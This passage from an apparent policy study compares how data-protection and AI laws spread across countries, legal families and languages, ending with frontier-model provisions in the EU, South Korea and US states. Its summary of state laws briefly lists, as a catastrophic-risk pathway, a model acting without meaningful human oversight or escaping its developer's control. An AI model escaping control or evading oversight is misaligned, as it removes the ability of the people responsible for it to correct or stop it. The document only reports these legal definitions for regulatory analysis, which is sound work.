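These networks are the closest thing data protection has to an organized language channel, but they do not separate the influence of language from that of legal family. Madagascar shares French, French-style civil law and a colonial past with France. The Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking members of the Ibero-American network also share a legal family. The Commonwealth network includes mixed systems such as South Africa's, but its members share English and a history of British rule.

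The networks also spread much the same content. A drafter in Antananarivo would get a version of the EU's rules in French, and one in Montevideo would get a version in Spanish. Where one source dominates, a network can affect how soon a country legislates and how much help its drafters get, but it has less effect on which model they use.

### Africa and Latin America

In case studies, Boshe and Goberna Caride found that African legislators who drew on the European model often left out some of the EU's basic principles. The laws of Algeria, Egypt and Mauritania omit transparency. Ghana's omits integrity and confidentiality, and Nigeria's omits data minimization (collecting no more than necessary) and purpose limitation (using data only for the stated reason).

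Boshe and Goberna Caride cannot tell whether the omissions were deliberate. But Algeria, Egypt and Mauritania share Arabic, a French legal inheritance and a region, so copying among them is one possible explanation. Boshe and Goberna Caride also mention countries that treat personal data as family property, with rights that heirs can inherit. They see this as an adjustment to communal African values. However, all four of their examples (Algeria, Mauritania, Rwanda and Tunisia) have French or Belgian civil-law backgrounds, so a shared legal source could explain the rule equally well.

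Common-law countries in Africa used the EU's text just as openly. Kenya's 2019 act closely resembles the GDPR in structure and content, and a Kenyan court noted that the act took its definition of personal data from the GDPR. Nigeria's rules went further by making the GDPR and European judges' interpretations of it persuasive authority wherever the rules had a gap. This let Nigerian lawyers draw on case law from outside their own legal family, whereas the foreign case law used in common-law countries had previously been mainly English.

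Data protection in Latin America started with habeas data, people's right to find out what information others hold about them and correct it. Guatemala, Nicaragua and Brazil wrote it into their constitutions in the 1980s, before the EU's directive existed. It came out of the experience of military rule, when families were searching for relatives who had disappeared.

That history still affects what legislators will borrow. None of the four countries that Carrillo and Jackson studied adopted the European "right to be forgotten", which lets people have old information about themselves removed from search results. Critics in the region regard it as a form of censorship. The Dominican Republic's constitutional court struck down a GDPR-like law because it kept people from using their rights against the state's intelligence agencies.

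Carrillo and Jackson report that countries in the region never adopted the GDPR's main new elements verbatim. They usually kept the substance but changed the language, often leaving the details to regulators. Mexico's 2017 law on public bodies accepts tacit consent, treating silence as agreement once someone has received a privacy notice. The GDPR expressly forbids this.

Drafting records can leave out a foreign influence, as Chile's did. The president's introduction to a 2017 reform bill named the OECD's standards as the bill's models and did not mention the GDPR, but the bill included the GDPR's new right to data portability, which lets people move their data from one company to another. A researcher who read only the introduction would have missed the EU's influence, and a comparison of the wording alone might have missed it too.

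### Japan, Singapore and Southeast Asia

*The EU's Digital Footprint* (Zhang, 2025) compared Japanese and Singaporean law with the EU's on 28 points at three dates each. The counts below show how many new EU elements each country had added by each date.

| Country | First date | Second date | Third date | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Japan** | 3 (2005) | 12 (2016) | 2 (2022) | 17 |
| **Singapore** | 4 (2002) | 3 (2013) | 2 (2022) | 9 |

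Of the two countries, Japan is further from Europe in language, yet it borrowed more. Zhang attributes this to long contact between officials. Japan joined the OECD in 1964 and helped draft its 1980 privacy guidelines. Masao Horibe, who sat on the OECD's expert group, later played a leading part in writing Japan's law and chaired its regulator. Japan then negotiated with the EU over trade and data, and created an independent regulator partly to meet the EU's conditions for approval.

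Zhang attributes Singapore's choices to competition. Hong Kong, a rival trading hub, passed a privacy law in 1996. In 2002 a Singaporean committee warned that weak protection could put local businesses at a disadvantage, since the EU was one of the city's largest export markets. The government began with a voluntary code and did not legislate until 2012.

Zhang chose the two countries because they are both rich, trade heavily with the EU and have mature data laws, but the study does not account for their different legal families. Japan's German-derived system may have made European rules easier to accept, while common-law Singapore may have preferred a lighter approach. Two countries are too few to choose between this explanation and Zhang's.

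According to Zhang's summary, a 2024 study by Gregory Corning found that in the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, growing digital economies created the demand for privacy laws and the GDPR supplied a template. The Philippines has a mixed legal system, Singapore has English common law, Thailand adopted its codes without being colonized, and Indonesia inherited Dutch civil law. The four countries also legislate in different languages. If all four drew on the same source, neither legal family nor shared language explains their choice of model. BSA (2026), a software industry group, reports that every major market in Southeast Asia now has a national privacy law, including Vietnam, whose law took effect on 1 January 2026.

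But Asian governments chose which parts of the GDPR to adopt. By 2021, according to Saliou, only seven Asian states had adopted or were considering a right to data portability. China borrowed much of the GDPR's consumer protection but rejected its premise that privacy is a fundamental right. Clarisse Girot, then a privacy expert in the region, told Saliou that the EU's influence could weaken as Asian countries trade more with each other.

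### Where text distance misleads

Two laws can have different effects even when the distance between their texts is low. Spamann refused to measure company laws by computer for this reason. In data protection, Tunisia modeled its privacy law on France's but exempted public bodies from the duties on data processing. Such an exemption can take only a sentence or two, so it would hardly change the distance between two long statutes, but it frees the government from much of the law.

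Translation causes the opposite error. Clause A from the worked example can show both:

| Text compared with clause A | Effect | Jaccard distance |
|---|---|---|
| The controller need not notify the authority of a breach within 72 hours. | Opposite rule | 0.23 |
| The controller shall notify the authority of a serious breach without delay. | Similar rule, but looser | 0.43 |
| The person responsible must inform the agency of any violation within three days. | Nearly the same rule | 0.85 |

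The last clause is what a translator might produce from a foreign law that copied clause A. Brazilian law calls a data processor an *operador*, while Mexican and Uruguayan law use *encargado*, literally the person in charge. A translator who knows the GDPR will write "processor" for both terms, which makes the laws look closer to the GDPR than a literal translation would.

In McNicholas and Crum's benchmarks, the Italian article, a known case of American influence, scored 0.921, almost the same as the unrelated tax rules at 0.926. The Jaccard measure barely detected a rule that had been borrowed from English into Italian and from common law into civil law. Their finding that regions matter more than direct copying may therefore partly reflect language, because the laws of neighbors that share a language can look alike, while a faithful translation of the GDPR does not look like the original.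 Their presentation does not explain how they handled translations.

Newer methods reduce the difficulty. *Towards Automatic Comparison of Data Privacy Documents* (Kawintiranon and Liu, 2021) used a language model called BERT to turn passages of GDPR-like laws into lists of numbers that reflect meaning as well as wording, and calculated the cosine distance between them. This worked better than simpler methods on a small set of hand-labeled passages, but it might not detect a missing duty or an added "not".

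The alternative is to count features, as Greenleaf, Zhang, and Carrillo and Jackson did. This works across languages and catches borrowed rules that have been reworded, but it depends on the researcher's judgment. Zhang counted Singapore's right to withdraw consent as a match for the EU's right to object, although the GDPR treats them as separate rights. Carrillo and Jackson gave Mexico credit for requiring data-protection officers because its law requires public bodies to set up committees that do similar work. Another researcher could reasonably have scored both countries lower.

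## General AI laws: who has legislated and what they borrowed

Data-protection laws took about fifty years to reach 172 countries, and general AI laws have only begun to spread. By late 2026 the EU and seven countries outside it had passed one, and none of the seven belongs to the common-law family. This is much weaker evidence that AI laws spread through legal families than it appears, given what the laws contain and which sources their drafters used.

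### The laws passed so far

The fullest record is *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025) by the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organization of national parliaments. The IPU updated it in May 2026, and it covers 68 countries. PPC Land's *Asia's AI laws are finally here and they couldn't be more different*, an article on a marketing news site, gives exact dates for four Asian laws. Comparitech's *AI legislation*, a survey by a consumer technology site, describes what several of the laws require.

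| Jurisdiction | Passed | In force | Legal family | Language of the law | Foreign model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Peru** | July 2023 | July 2023 | French civil law | Spanish | EU's draft act |
| **EU** | June 2024 | August 2024, in stages | Mostly civil law | 24 languages | OECD, for the definition of AI |
| **South Korea** | December 2024 | January 2026 | German civil law | Korean | EU, for some terms |
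| **El Salvador** | February 2025 | 2025 | French civil law | Spanish | None named |
| **Japan** | May 2025 | June 2025 | German civil law | Japanese | None named |
| **Kazakhstan** | October 2025 | January 2026 | Civil law, formerly socialist | Kazakh, Russian | Resembles the EU's act |
| **Vietnam** | December 2025 | March 2026 | Civil law, with French and socialist influence | Vietnamese | EU, for risk tiers |
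| **Taiwan** | December 2025 | January 2026 | German civil law | Chinese | None named |

PPC Land dates Taiwan's act to 8 January 2025, but it also says the four Asian laws came within 13 months, which fits January 2026 better.

The last column relies mostly on outside observers who compared the finished laws. That is weaker evidence than a drafter's own statement.

Totals depend on what counts as a general AI law. Comparitech finds 33 countries with comprehensive AI legislation, 27 of them EU members. It includes China, although IPU describes China's main rules on generative AI as an administrative guideline that several agencies issued together, and some participants in China's 2025 legislative session were still asking for a dedicated AI law. Italy passed its own AI act in September 2025, partly to apply the EU's act, so it does not count as a separate adopter here.

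More laws may follow. According to IPU, bills in Brazil, Chile, Uzbekistan and Bahrain have each passed one chamber.

### Common-law countries that considered a law

Several common-law governments have looked at general AI legislation, and a few have drafted it.

| Country | What lawmakers considered | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | A private member's bill in the House of Lords to create an AI authority | Lapsed at the 2024 election, reintroduced in March 2025, not passed |
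| **Canada** | The government's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022 | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| **Australia** | Mandatory rules for high-risk AI, with a general AI act as one option | Government chose a national plan instead in December 2025 |
| **India** | A 2024 bill to create a national AI regulator, and narrower bills on employees and deepfakes | Not passed |
| **Singapore** | No general bill | Voluntary frameworks, plus a 2024 act on election deepfakes |
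| **Kenya** | A bill with an AI regulator and risk classes | Senate began debating it in February 2026 |
| **Nigeria** | Four proposals merged into one bill | Reached second reading in December 2024, still pending |

Australia best fits the structural theory, which expects common-law governments to rely on existing law and on remedies after harm occurs. AI Policy Observatory's *All country summaries*, compiled at the University of Zurich, reports that the government set out three options in 2024: adding the new rules to existing regulation, passing a framework law, or passing an AI act for the whole economy. After consulting, it decided against AI-specific legislation and chose to update existing privacy, consumer and copyright law. But Australia also imports most of its AI systems and wants its rules to work alongside those of other countries, so a civil-law country in that position might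 have done the same.

Canada fits the theory badly. Its government proposed a general act with safety requirements for "high-impact" systems and criminal penalties for reckless use, but the bill failed because Parliament ran out of time before voting on it. Kenya and Nigeria are considering new regulators. The US state of Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination, which a count of national laws leaves out.

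Counting statutes also misses borrowing in voluntary rules. Hong Kong has no AI act, but its Digital Policy Office issued a guideline in April 2025 that sorts AI uses into four tiers: unacceptable, high, limited and low risk. The first three names match the EU's, and the EU calls its fourth tier "minimal". Hong Kong, a common-law jurisdiction that long took its company law from Britain, has thus taken its AI categories directly or indirectly from the EU.

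### Testing the link with legal family

Fisher's exact test is suited to small counts like these. It takes the number of adopters as given and calculates the probability that chance alone would divide them between two groups at least as unevenly as observed.

La Porta and colleagues list 42 common-law and 108 civil-law countries. If their list includes all 27 EU members and the seven other adopters, with Ireland and Cyprus in the common-law group, then counting the EU as one adopter replaces 25 civil-law and two common-law countries with one civil-law entry.

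| How the EU counts | Family | Adopted | Not adopted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **As one adopter** | Common law | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| | Civil law | 8 | 76 | 84 |
| **As 27 adopters** | Common law | 2 | 40 | 42 |
| | Civil law | 32 | 76 | 108 |

In the first count, all eight adopters are in the civil-law group. If legal family made no difference, the chance that the first adopter would come from that group would be 84/124, the chance that the second would too would be 83/123, and so on down to 77/117 for the eighth. Multiplying these fractions gives a chance of about 0.040 that all eight would come from the civil-law group.

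The usual two-sided test also counts results at least as unlikely in the other direction, which here means six or more common-law adopters. This raises the probability to about 0.053, just above the conventional cutoff of 0.05, so the result is borderline.

Counting the 27 EU members separately lowers the two-sided figure to about 0.00085, or roughly 1 in 1,200. The result is therefore either borderline or very strong, depending on how the EU is counted.

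The first result is also fragile. If Kenya passed its bill, 1 of 40 common-law countries would have a law, and the figure would rise from 0.053 to about 0.27. The figure also depends on which statutes count as adoptions. Those of the EU, South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan put substantial duties on companies, while the other four mostly set principles or promote the industry. If only the first four count, the figure is about 0.30.

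Even a robust result would not show that legal family caused the difference. Counting EU members separately treats one joint decision as 27 independent ones, the mistake Galton warned about in 1889. Ireland has the AI Act because it belongs to the EU, so its case provides little evidence about common-law legislators. Counting the EU once avoids this problem, but it means assigning a body with members from both traditions to one family.

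South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Vietnam all have civil-law systems, but they are also in the same region, compete in some of the same industries, and passed their AI laws within about a year of each other. One government's law may have prompted the next, regardless of legal family. Their systems also come from different branches of civil law, so the number of civil-law adopters is not evidence that they all copied one country.

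Language could also explain the pattern. Outside the EU, no country whose legislators work mainly in English has passed a general AI law. That group includes nearly all the common-law countries, so the zero in the first count could reflect the influence of English-language debates in Britain and the United States. The Philippines could have helped separate the two explanations because it legislates in English but has a mixed legal system. The IPU reports nine AI bills in the Philippine House of Representatives, six of them comprehensive, but no law.

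The wording of the laws and the record of who drafted them are better evidence.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills into one act in December 2024. The act imposes extra duties for "high-impact" AI, such as hiring tools. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, companies must tell users when a product uses generative AI and label content that people could mistake for reality.

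Anda Bologa, a researcher at CEPA, a think tank that works on relations between Europe and the United States, finds the EU's vocabulary of risk and transparency in the act but few of its obligations:

| | EU AI Act | South Korean act |
|---|---|---|
| **Banned practices** | Nine, including social scoring | None |
| **Before a high-risk system goes on sale** | Detailed checks and technical documentation, with outside assessment for some systems | A risk review filed with the science ministry, and outside certification only if the developer wants it |
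| **Largest fine** | 7% of worldwide turnover | ₩30 million (about €21,000) |

Apart from a safety duty for models trained with very large amounts of compute, South Korea's AI act regulates uses and content. Its maximum fine is about €21,000, while the EU's is €700 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. The Korean fine gives companies little reason to fear the regulator, although the science ministry can also suspend a service that threatens safety. The government pairs the act with tax breaks and research funds for domestic AI companies. After the act took effect, Semafor's *South Korea poised to trump EU in AI safety laws* (2026) suggested that the country could become the global leader in AI safety regulation, because the EU was postponing some of its own rules.

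It is less clear who brought in the EU's terms. The IPU's account of the drafting names no foreign adviser, but it mentions the legislature's research service, which proposed rules on labeling AI-generated content in October 2024, two months before the vote.

Japan is a useful comparison because its codes also descend from German law and it legislated only five months later. Its government had long preferred voluntary guidelines because it feared holding back innovation and foreign investment. The 2025 act sets up a national AI strategy and a headquarters to run it. Officials can investigate misuse, name the companies involved and recommend corrections, but the act contains no fines. IAPP's *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* calls it a light-touch law that encourages companies to cooperate with the government.

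South Korea and Japan are in the same region and both have legal systems influenced by German law, but only South Korea adopted the EU's risk vocabulary. Neither country's AI law shows a specifically German influence, which would be hard to find because Germany's general AI law is the EU's. This rules out the best test for separating the effect of legal ancestry from that of other channels, which would be whether Korean and Japanese drafters turned to German models.

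Japan borrowed heavily from the EU in data protection, where it stood to gain an adequacy decision. The AI Act offers no such reward, which may be why Japan felt free to write a different AI law.

### Vietnam and Kazakhstan

In June 2025, Vietnam's National Assembly passed a law on the digital technology industry that included risk controls for AI. In December it replaced those provisions with a separate AI law. That law took effect in March 2026, as Arab News published *Brave new world*, a survey of AI rules around the world.

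Vietnam took the idea of risk tiers from the EU, and the Ministry of Science and Technology changed the tiers during drafting. An earlier draft had four, with banned systems at the top, as in the AI Act. The final law has three (high, medium and low) and deals with forbidden acts in a separate article. It still bans some practices and regulates others by risk, so counting tiers alone would understate its similarity to the EU model.

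Other parts of Vietnam's law resemble the AI Act. It requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI and to label AI-generated content. It forbids systems that exploit children's vulnerabilities, and it exempts national defense. But according to Comparitech, it leaves out the EU rule that employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. Vietnam also lets developers train AI on lawfully published material under certain conditions, while the EU lets rights holders opt out.

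IPU says only that the Vietnamese law drew on international practices, but shared language is unlikely to have been the channel. Vietnamese is not an official EU language, so the drafters must have read the AI Act in another language or in an unofficial translation. French was the language of colonial law in Vietnam, but few officials there now work in it, so the drafters more likely relied on English or machine translation.

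Kazakhstan went further than South Korea in adopting EU-style bans. Its law, which Comparitech describes as broadly in line with the AI Act but less detailed, prohibits social scoring and systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. It also bans inferring people's emotions without their consent, whereas the EU bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and schools, regardless of consent. Kazakhstan also added a requirement that AI systems be energy-efficient.

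Legislators in South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan adopted parts of the EU's approach, although Korean, Vietnamese and Kazakh are not EU languages. This suggests that legislators don't need to read a foreign statute in the original to borrow from it. Their drafters may still have found the more detailed guidance and the debates behind the AI Act harder to use, which could help explain why they borrowed mostly categories.

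### Brazil

Brazil's bill has the best-documented history of the four cases. In 2022 the president of the Senate, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed a commission of jurists to replace several competing AI bills with one text. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024), the commission worked on it for a year. It reported in December 2022, and in May 2023 Pacheco introduced a bill based on its work. The Senate approved a revised version in December 2024.

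Brazil's commission of jurists fits Spamann's view of how legal models spread, in which lawyers look abroad for a starting text. The jurists finished before the EU had settled the AI Act, so their European source must have been the European Commission's 2021 proposal or an amended draft. They could read the proposal in Portuguese, but Brazil also shares a civil-law ancestry with most of the EU, so this does not show that language determined their choice of source.

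The jurists borrowed the basic design. The bill requires developers to assess each system's risk before using it, bans systems with "excessive" risk, and requires impact assessments for "high-risk" systems. AI Policy Observatory notes that the bill names two risk classes, while the EU has four. The bill's high-risk uses include hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and biometric identification, all of which are also on the EU's list.

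Brazil's bill also adds provisions that the EU left out. People affected by an AI system would have rights to know that they are dealing with one, to get an explanation of its decisions, and to contest them. The bill includes a rule on civil liability for harm that AI causes, while the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability directive in February 2025. Caldero (2026), in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, reports that the bill would also make AI developers pay rights holders.

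Some of these additions reflect differences in legislative powers and existing law. The EU has limited powers over fundamental rights, which pushed it toward product-safety rules. Brazil's Congress has no such limit, and Brazilian data-protection law already lets people ask for a review of automated decisions. The jurists could therefore combine European product rules with a Brazilian tradition of individual rights.

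Critics say Brazil's bill still follows the EU too closely. The AI Act works alongside separate EU laws on online platforms, digital markets and data, and Brazil would adopt only one part of that system. Others argue that strict rules do not suit a country that is still behind in AI research.

The bill has stalled in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), a law firm article, reports that the Chamber's speaker and the bill's rapporteur, the deputy who steers it through, had agreed on a final report on 19 May 2026 and a vote on 27 May. Neither happened. In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections. The bill was still in the Chamber in early November. Before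 the elections, *Brazil's AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Barbieri Advogados, expected a delay to 2027 if the Chamber did not vote by August. If the Chamber changes the bill significantly, it will go back to the Senate.

In December 2025 Brazil's government introduced a companion bill on who would enforce the AI rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation and Governance* explains that the country's data-protection authority would oversee AI wherever no sector regulator did. It could issue binding rules on incident reports and impact assessments. Officials used to a GDPR-like law would then be interpreting an AI law that also came partly from Europe, so the earlier borrowing could shape how Brazil applies its AI rules.

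### Peru and El Salvador

Peru's Congress passed its AI law in July 2023, eleven months before the EU adopted the AI Act, so any European influence on the law came from the draft act. The IPU says the EU's risk-based approach and ethical guidelines have influenced legislation in countries including Peru. CEPA counts two Peruvian AI laws that echo the European model.

The 2023 act borrowed very little of the EU's detail. It sets out principles, including risk-based safety standards, and names the government departments responsible for AI. A government decree supplied some of the missing detail in September 2025 by listing forbidden and high-risk uses. Latin American legislators had often left the details of data protection law to regulators too.

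Peru mainly left out enforcement. CEPA reports that analysts warn the country lacks the oversight needed to make its laws work. IPU describes a later bill in Congress, number 07033, as modeled on the AI Act. This suggests that the 2023 law had not copied the Act in full, since the bill's sponsors would otherwise have had little reason to propose it. The IPU and CEPA accounts do not establish whether the influence on the 2023 law came directly from Brussels, through Spanish advisers or from elsewhere in Latin America. Records of who drafted the law could help to show this.

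El Salvador shares Peru's language, branch of civil law and region, but its February 2025 law takes the opposite approach. It promotes AI research, protects companies from liability during pilot tests and creates an agency to register AI projects. Comparitech reports that the law has no list of banned practices and that a legislator complained that only one provision dealt with ethics.

Drafters in El Salvador and Peru could use the Spanish text of the AI Act equally easily, but sharing its language did not make their governments want to adopt its model. The two governments seem to have had different aims. Colombia's bill, which also uses EU-style risk classes, is closer to Peru's approach.

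### The dispute over the AI Act's influence

Well before most of these laws existed, researchers disagreed about how far the AI Act would spread. In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively forecast that both kinds of Brussels effect were likely for parts of the planned Act. They expected companies to apply EU rules abroad, especially large American technology firms selling systems that the EU would class as high-risk, and other governments to copy some of the rules.

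Marco Almada and Anca Radu, writing as the EU was completing the Act, expected it to have a more limited effect. They saw little reason for the bans to spread through the market, because a company can withdraw a banned system from Europe and still sell it elsewhere. They thought the high-risk rules and the rules for models with systemic risk were more likely to spread, because large providers would find it expensive to maintain separate European versions. They considered legislatures less likely to copy the Act than companies were to comply with it voluntarily, since other countries can protect rights directly instead of relying on product-safety law.

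They also warned that a country short of technical expertise might copy the EU's text to save work, and then assume that it had protected fundamental rights. But the EU designed much of the Act to make products safe, an approach that works badly for harms that are hard to measure. If they are right, Brazil's additions are a better response to the EU model than a faithful copy would be.

Ben Crum, a political scientist in Amsterdam, argued in 2025 that the Act is better understood as an experiment than as a ready-made world standard, and that regulators will revise it as they learn. On that view, a government is sensible to wait for results before copying the Act.

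Bologa's article for CEPA, also from 2025, was the most skeptical. It found few copycats: Peru had legislated along European lines, and only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. It gave three reasons for the weak response:

- **Complexity:** the Act combines product-safety audits, fundamental-rights tests and voluntary codes. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo calls the result a "patchwork effect."
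- **Timing:** in Almada and Radu's view, the EU moved ahead of the international talks in the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe.
- **Cost:** companies have to pay for documentation and checks before they sell anything, while Britain and Japan let them release products first and monitor the results.

The article treats Canada's bill as pending, although it lapsed in January 2025. It predates the Kazakh and Vietnamese laws, both of which follow the EU more closely than South Korea's does. It also omits bills in Morocco and Türkiye that IPU links to the AI Act. Morocco has a French legal background and Türkiye took its civil code from Switzerland, so EU influence on bills extends beyond one branch of civil law. Kenya's bill uses risk classes, which may be a sign of EU influence in a common-law country.

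The article's judgment about South Korea still holds and applies more widely. Legislators outside Europe have adopted risk classes, transparency duties and, in a few cases, bans. They have been much slower to adopt expensive pre-sale checks or fines based on worldwide turnover. Siegmann and Anderljung were right to expect partial copying, but complying with most of these laws would cost a company far less than complying with the EU's.

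Trade does not explain the pattern well either. South Korea and Vietnam both have free-trade agreements with the EU, but so do Japan and Singapore, which did not follow the EU's approach to AI. Pressure from outside Europe may have reduced the Act's appeal. Arab News reports that the Trump administration and businesses worried about growth have resisted new AI rules. Because the EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk AI, governments cannot yet see whether those duties work.

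The AI Act has been in force for little more than two years and, unlike the GDPR, which built on the 1995 directive, it had no predecessor. Slow early adoption by other countries is therefore weak evidence of how many will eventually follow it.

### What national AI strategies have in common

Many more governments have published an AI strategy than have passed an AI law. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched for strategies in 205 countries and territories and found that 95 countries had one by the end of 2025. They read 74 national strategies and three regional ones, and recorded the goals, methods and principles in each.

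| Element | Strategies that include it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Fewer than 30 of the strategies focused on legislation or regulation, which helps explain why so few general AI laws exist. Governments everywhere want domestic research and skilled workers, and most say AI should be ethical, but most did not plan to achieve this mainly through new statutes.

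The similarities do not show that governments copied each other, since almost any government would want to support research whether or not its neighbors did. The coding also records only whether a theme appears, not how much space or money it gets, so one sentence about ethics could count as much as a detailed program.

Faveri and Bhasin's study left out strategies that were not available in English, which removes many of the documents that could show whether Spanish- or French-speaking governments influenced each other. Governments that publish their strategies in English may also be more interested in foreign investors and international organizations, so the remaining strategies could be more alike than the full set.

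Faveri and Bhasin found that African countries' strategies matched the African Union's more closely than EU members' strategies matched the EU's. The African Union includes common-law and civil-law countries and works in several languages, so its influence could spread across legal families and languages. But several members published their strategies before the African Union adopted its own in 2024, so some of the resemblance could come from the African Union drawing on its members' ideas.

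## Frontier-risk provisions: where they exist and how they got there

Frontier-risk provisions have not spread to the same places as general AI laws. No common-law country outside the EU has passed a general AI law, but three American states have passed statutes aimed only at developers of the most capable models. The EU and South Korea also have binding frontier-risk provisions, within their general AI laws. These five cases are far too few for a statistical test, but in several we can trace where a number or definition came from.

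### The five provisions

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Act describes these duties broadly, and the details are in the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which providers can voluntarily sign and follow to show that they comply.

South Korea's provision is Article 32 of its AI Basic Act, and a presidential decree sets the threshold. The American statutes are California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's SB 315.

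Latham & Watkins' client alert *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three state laws. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares state laws and bills with the EU's rules. For South Korea, *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) is by Shin & Kim, a law firm that took part in the discussions leading up to the Act, and Cooley lists the penalties. The Next Web's "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." (August 2026) gives the EU's maximum fine.

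| | EU | South Korea | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Applies from** | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026, with fines suspended for at least a year | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with most duties on large developers from 2028 |
| **Compute threshold** | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | 10²⁶ FLOP, plus two other conditions | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
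| **Main duties** | Evaluate models, reduce risks, secure models | Assess and reduce risks, run a risk-management system, send results to the ministry | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each model, send the state quarterly risk summaries | Same as California, plus registration | Same as New York |
| **Outside audit** | Not in the Act; the Code asks for outside evaluation, with exceptions | None listed | No | No | Every year |
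| **Incident reports** | 2 to 15 days under the Code | Must monitor and respond; no deadline listed | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| **Largest fine** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | ₩30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

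Illinois's reporting window is probably 72 hours, the figure Latham & Watkins gave a week after the governor signed the law on 7 July 2026. CSIS gives 15 days, but its analysis stops in June.

The three state laws define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm has to come about in one of three ways:

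- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

EU rules cover more kinds of harm. Under the Code, providers also have to consider risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. The Act's list of serious incidents includes serious harm to a single person, property or the environment. The Code gives providers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other harms.

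South Korea's penalties are the weakest of the five. Cooley's list of finable offenses does not include breaking Article 32 itself. A developer that ignored the article would apparently be fined only if it then defied an order to comply, and the fine would be at most ₩30 million.

### Bills and plans

Two more American states have bills but no law. Massachusetts S. 2630 uses the same thresholds as California's law. Michigan H.B. 4668 would instead cover a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had spent more than $100 million on models in the previous year. It would require outside audits but leave developers to decide whether and how to report incidents. In June 2026, two representatives in Congress released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, whose section on frontier models follows the state laws.

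On 10 November 2026, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced legislation that would bind every frontier AI company operating in the country, and a new regulator to enforce it. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and report incidents to the government quickly. The government has not yet set a threshold or a starting date.

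Britain and Canada have not enacted the general AI bills that came before their parliaments. Published summaries of Brazil's bill, Vietnam's law and China's rules on generative AI deal mostly with uses and content. The summaries are too brief to rule out a clause on the most capable models, so those three countries are left out of the table but should not be counted as lacking such a rule.

### Which models the laws cover

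At full speed, the 10,000 chips that would reach the EU's threshold in under twelve days would need almost four months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The other conditions matter as much as the number:

| Hypothetical model | EU | South Korea | The three states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, developer with $10 billion in revenue | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, same developer | Covered | Covered if it meets the other two conditions | Covered in full |
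| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, start-up with $50 million in revenue | Covered | Covered if it meets the other two conditions | Lighter duties, mainly model and incident reports |
| 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, unusually dangerous abilities | Covered only if the Commission designates it | Not covered | Not covered |

In the states, any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP has to publish a report on it and report safety incidents, but only "large" developers, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have to publish a safety framework.

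South Korea's two other conditions are that the system uses the most advanced AI technology and is likely to have a wide and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. A model can therefore exceed 10²⁶ FLOP without being subject to the duty.

As of May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size of AI models and whose estimates CSIS cites, listed three models above 10²⁶ FLOP (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The EU's threshold would cover about six times as many models as the American one. Both counts are probably too low, because developers often keep their training compute secret. All three models above 10²⁶ came from American companies, so by these estimates South Korea's threshold applies only to foreign developers.

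CSIS also worries that a fixed number will go out of date as training becomes more efficient. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn (2026), two lawyers at the firm Cravath, criticize the use of FLOP counts to classify models too.

### From California's veto to three state laws

The American statutes derive from a failed bill, SB 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener sponsored in 2024. It went much further than the EU AI Act. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of at least $100 million, and some modified versions of such models. It would have imposed duties on developers, auditors, and the operators of computing clusters used for training. Developers would also have needed the ability to shut a model down completely.

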